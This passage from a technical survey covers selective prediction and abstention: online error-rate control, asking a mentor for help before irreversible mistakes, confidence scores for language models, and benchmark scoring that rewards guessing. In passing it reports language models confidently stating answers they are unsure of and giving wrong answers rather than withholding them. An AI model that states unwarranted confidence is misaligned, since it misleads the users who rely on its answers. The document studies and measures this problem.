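All these results require noise-free labels, a requirement that suits some computing problems better than medicine. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run and starts work on it early. The right branch later becomes known without noise. The results limit only the total number of mistakes, which could still fall on the inputs where an error does the most damage.

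### Checking the error rate as outcomes arrive

A system that sees the true outcome after every case can control its long-run error rate without a class of rules or a fixed population. Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, in *SafePredict*, describe a method that works with any model and any sequence of cases. It uses each prediction with some probability, and adjusts the odds of using the next one after every outcome. For a target error rate ε, it multiplies the odds by

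exp(η(ε − loss)),

where η sets how fast the system reacts. With a target of 5% and η = 0.5, a correct prediction raises the odds by 2.5% and a wrong one lowers them by 38%. Nineteen correct predictions exactly cancel one error, so the odds fall when the model's error rate is above 5% and rise when it is below.

As the number of used predictions grows, the ratio of expected errors among them to the expected number of used predictions ends up at or below the target. This limits selective risk, but only in the long run. Starting from even odds and with a well-chosen η, the ratio could still exceed the target by up to 1.6 percentage points after 10,000 used predictions. The system withholds only a finite number of predictions if the model's error rate stays below the target, but it may eventually withhold almost everything if the error rate stays above it.

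The odds depend on the model's overall record, so the method doesn't identify which patients' predictions are doubtful. Kocak and colleagues found that combining the method with a confidence threshold often reduced the number of withheld predictions. The method also requires the outcome of every withheld case, and in a hospital that outcome may depend on what the doctor did instead.

Labels are often late or expensive, so Drift2Act, the system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026), estimates the average loss over a recent window of cases from a random sample of labels. It adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper limit on that average. If the limit is above the target, the system stops relying on the model, hands cases over and prepares a stronger response, such as retraining or returning to an older version.

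The guarantee holds for losses between 0 and 1, however the cases change. With probability at least 1 − δ, the upper limit is at least as high as the window's true average loss at every step. The probability that the system ever misses a window whose average loss is above the target is therefore at most δ.

That average covers all the model's predictions in the window, so it isn't the selective risk of a system that withholds some of them. It also describes past cases. Suppose the window has 1,000 cases, the target is 5%, and the error rate jumps from 2% to 30%. The window's average exceeds the target only after 108 new cases, about 32 of them errors. The added margin may make the system react sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

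The fewer labels the system has, the more often it withholds predictions unnecessarily. If a hospital applies Hoeffding's inequality at a single moment, it needs about 600 labeled cases with no model errors to certify an average loss below 5% with 95% confidence. With fewer labels, it would have to defer its cases even if the model were perfect. In tests on tissue images, pictures in several styles and artificial data, Drift2Act almost never operated above the target loss and recovered quickly after changes, using moderate resources.

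### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A low average loss isn't enough when one mistake can be irreparable. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and each has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 22,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore evaluates an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. The agent can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

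Without further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its regret can approach 1, even when the mentor is always safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly risky, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

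The positive result relies on two assumptions. The first is that experience carries over between similar inputs. If the agent copies what the mentor did on another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The second is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. Such a class is learnable if it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the proof needs a stricter condition, which even simple cutoff rules fail.

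The agent learns to imitate the mentor, and asks for help at random times and whenever an input is unfamiliar, meaning far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take. Over T decisions on inputs with n dimensions, the agent departs from the mentor's choice about T^(1/(2n+1)) times. Each of these mistakes adds a risk of about L × T^(−2/(2n+1)), because the agent acts alone only on familiar inputs. The number of mistakes grows with T, but the total risk they add, called the regret, is about L × T^(−1/(2n+1)), which goes to zero as T grows.

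For a million decisions, the main terms in the paper's limits are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret | Share of decisions with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 87% |

With 25 dimensions, the agent asks its mentor about most decisions, and the limit on regret is useless because the logarithm alone pushes it above 1. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it protects little against errors if the mentor is careless.

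The assumption about similar inputs is also demanding. Two patients may have nearly identical records except that one is allergic to penicillin, and copying the treatment from one to the other could be fatal. The guarantee holds only if these two patients' descriptions are far apart. Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be catastrophic, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which they show is impossible in general without constant help.

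*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and who must also earn a high reward. If an agent asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar situations, its regret and requests for help per decision both approach zero on average as it makes more decisions. This holds even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start again.

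## Withholding answers from language models

A language model can withhold a prediction by writing "I don't know". Deciding when it should do so is harder than for a model that predicts death or survival, because the prediction is free text. The methods below limit the share of answers that are wrong, but none of them caps the loss from a single answer.

### What changes when the answer is text

In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write image captions. A classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of labels, but the number of possible captions is unlimited, so calibrated probabilities are often unavailable. Several captions can also describe the same image correctly. The researchers count a caption as wrong if its measured similarity to a reference caption is below a threshold, although their printed formula reverses the inequality.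 A stricter threshold raises the error rate even if the captions stay the same.

Many tests use another language model to grade answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn that such graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong, and the grader passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 1% of the right ones. The measured error rate is then 7.9%. A larger calibration sample would make this measurement more precise but wouldn't correct it to the true 10%.

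One answer can also mix true and false claims. If each answer makes ten independent claims, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true, then on average 5% of the claims are false, but about 40% of the answers contain at least one false claim. Kalai and colleagues count any such answer as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. A hospital that wants an error rate below 10% first has to decide whether to count false claims or answers that contain them, because this system meets the target only if the hospital counts claims.

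### Four scores for ten sampled answers

Suppose someone asks a model which city a little-known chemist came from, and the developer samples ten answers.

| Wording | Times sampled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 3 | Lyon |
| She came from Lyon | 2 | Lyon |
| Lyon, France | 1 | Lyon |
| Paris | 2 | Paris |
| From Paris | 1 | Paris |
| Marseille | 1 | Marseille |

Token probability multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The product is the probability of the whole wording. For "She came from Lyon", the four probabilities might be 0.25, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.83, which gives 0.20. The result is low mostly because of the 0.25 for "She", which reflects uncertainty about how to start the sentence rather than about the city. The one-word answer "Lyon" might have a probability of 0.30, although six of the ten samples name Lyon.

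Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. Obtaining it requires no access to token probabilities, but the percentage is itself generated text and may be unreliable. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was actually unsure of.

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. It is 60% if the developer groups the samples by meaning and 30% if the wording has to match exactly.

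Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, applies the entropy formula to the same groups. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.90. The entropy over the six wordings is higher, at 1.70, because it also counts differences in phrasing. A second model usually groups the answers by meaning, and its mistakes change the score. If it put "Lyon, France" and "Lyon" in different groups, the entropy over meanings would rise to 1.17.

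Now suppose the chemist actually came from Grenoble, and a different model answers "Lyon" all ten times.

| Score | Mixed answers | Same false answer ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording "Lyon" | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement | 60% | 100% |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.90 | 0 |

The false answer passes any reasonable threshold on all four scores. The scores depend only on how strongly the model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a false claim that appears often in its training text. Agreement works much better when a model makes a new guess each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

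Sampling also takes computing time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, propose a rule that stops sampling once one answer is clearly ahead and refuses to answer if the sampling budget is too small for any answer to get clearly ahead. If the model's true probabilities are 60% for Lyon, 30% for Paris and 10% for Marseille, a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 82 samples to identify the most likely answer with at most a 5% chance of error. On arithmetic word problems, a version without a formal guarantee used 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. The formal guarantee is only that the rule will probably identify the model's most likely answer, which may be false.

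### Checking answers against outside evidence

A system needs information from outside a model to catch a false answer that the model always repeats. Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model to measure how well a caption matches its image. The raw match scores weren't reliable enough, because equally good matches could score very differently. So they retrieve similar images with known captions, average the numerical representations of those captions, and compare the new caption with that average. They also check whether the new caption matches better than plausible wrong ones. This method ranked errors better than the raw scores did, but it can still fail if both models have learned the same error.

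Abdaljalil and colleagues use written evidence instead. Their system splits each scientific claim into two to four conditions, marks some as critical and compares each one with every sentence of the evidence. It rejects the claim if any sentence contradicts a critical condition, and accepts it if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise it answers "not enough information". For the biomedical questions in PubMedQA, it answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none.

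The study assumes that withholding an answer incurs no loss. Under that assumption, Chow's rule would withhold every answer that had any chance of being wrong, so a user would need to assign a realistic loss to withholding in order to choose a threshold.

Accuracy without withholding ranged from 35% to 56% on PubMedQA and from 39.5% to 40.5% on the claims in SciFact. Errors on SciFact fell when the system withheld a fifth of its answers, but this test probably can't show whether the system distinguishes true claims from false ones. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, accuracy on SciFact was 100% and the F1 score averaged over the three labels was 0.333, which is possible only if every test claim has the same correct label. That label was apparently "not enough information", the system's default answer. The main SciFact scores are also consistent with this explanation.

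Splitting questions into conditions lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, from 55% to 35% with GPT-5.2. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that the system is more cautious without the split, but both figures include every answer, so withholding can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that more conditions create more chances for a false contradiction. Three critical conditions and ten sentences require 30 comparisons. If each had an independent 2% chance of a false contradiction, the system would wrongly answer "no" to 45% of the questions whose answer is "yes".

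### A threshold for each group of questions

A developer can use a calibration sample to set a threshold on any of these scores that limits the error rate, but the error rate across all questions can stay within the limit while the rate on one subject is high. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets thresholds for nested groups, such as all questions, each subject, and each level of difficulty within a subject.

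1. Divide the allowed failure probability, 5%, equally among the groups.
2. Start with the narrowest groups. For each one, choose the loosest of 100 thresholds at which the binomial limit on the error rate is at most the target, 10%.
3. Remove the calibration questions that these thresholds let through, and use the rest to set a threshold for the next broader group.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of its narrowest group first and then those of the broader groups. Withhold the answer if it passes none of them.

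The method applies a broader group's threshold to questions from any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions. This lets the small group use the broader group's data, but gives it no guarantee of its own. If the broader threshold accepts 100 questions and the model gets eight wrong, the 8% error rate meets the target even if all eight errors come from a small group with 16 of those questions, giving that group a 50% error rate. Errors can also be concentrated in a larger group when the broader threshold accepts questions that the group's own threshold rejected.

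Even 30 questions may be too few. With five groups, each is allowed a failure probability of 1%, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 44 answers, even if all of them are right.

The researchers tested three small open models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, using half for calibration and half for testing in each of 500 random splits. ARC-Challenge has only one subject, so the relevant groups were difficulty levels.

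| Model | Error rate with every answer used | Single threshold: error rate | Single threshold: coverage | Group thresholds: error rate | Group thresholds: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 1.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 69.5% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

With a single threshold, the test error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the splits. With group thresholds, this happened in none of the splits for Qwen and Llama and in 3% for Gemma. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold tightened to match the coverage of the group thresholds protected the worst-served group about equally well.

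The proof of the guarantee has the same kind of gap as the proof for SGR, because it doesn't correct for choosing among 100 thresholds on the same data. Salem and colleagues attribute the single threshold's failures to the small calibration sample, but the binomial limit for a fixed threshold is valid at any sample size. The uncorrected choice of threshold and random variation in the test halves probably both contributed. The version used in the experiments also reuses calibration questions across levels, which further weakens its guarantee.

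Group thresholds helped more when the mix of questions changed. When hard questions made up half of the test instead of a third, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, but it never did with separate thresholds for each level of difficulty. Changing the instructions can also invalidate a threshold. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason before answering, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered it to 6.7%, with coverage of 36%.

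These results come from multiple-choice tests, where a developer can compare the probabilities of a fixed list of options, so they may not carry over to free text. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from one set of open-ended questions to another, the system withheld every answer. They attribute this to differences between the two sets, but the system still withheld every answer when they calibrated on 500 labelled questions from the second set alone.

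Grading errors also affect how often the system answers. When the researchers flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, coverage for Qwen with a single threshold fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, because the flips raised the measured error rate above the true one. They conclude that label noise makes the method more cautious. A grader that passes plausible but false answers instead lowers the measured error rate, which lets the system answer too often.

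### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep giving confident false answers partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. In most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than withholding, even when a model guesses someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

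A model will be unsure of some facts however well it learns. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to withhold these answers, but tests that don't penalize errors discourage that.

Suppose a wrong answer costs c points. Answering then earns more than withholding on average if

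p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and withholding scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. At 70%, it loses 0.2. The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90% if it loses 9. This is Chow's rule again, because withholding scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 less.

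Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 68 | 32 | 68 | −28 |
| Withhold when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A tester sets a confidence threshold t by making the penalty for a wrong answer t/(1 − t). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in each question's instructions and adding such penalties to the main benchmarks. Testers could then vary the threshold and check whether the model withholds answers accordingly.

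The argument for this change is based on the incentives and the survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules. A penalty also doesn't help if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. A model that is 95% confident the chemist came from Lyon will still answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

### How often models answer wrongly instead of withholding

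*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not withheld ones. In the first results, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on November 16, 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

The company launched a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), in October. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partially right and withheld answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with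 14%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model knows much, because a model that withholds every answer has a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. The net score is more informative, since withholding every answer earns 0.

The published scores are enough to work out roughly how two leading models responded to the questions in the newer version.

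| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than withholding one. With no penalty for wrong answers, it scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, though both models might have withheld more answers if they had been told about that penalty.

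Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 withholds answers to factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. It would have scored higher than Mythos 5 if wrong answers carried no penalty.
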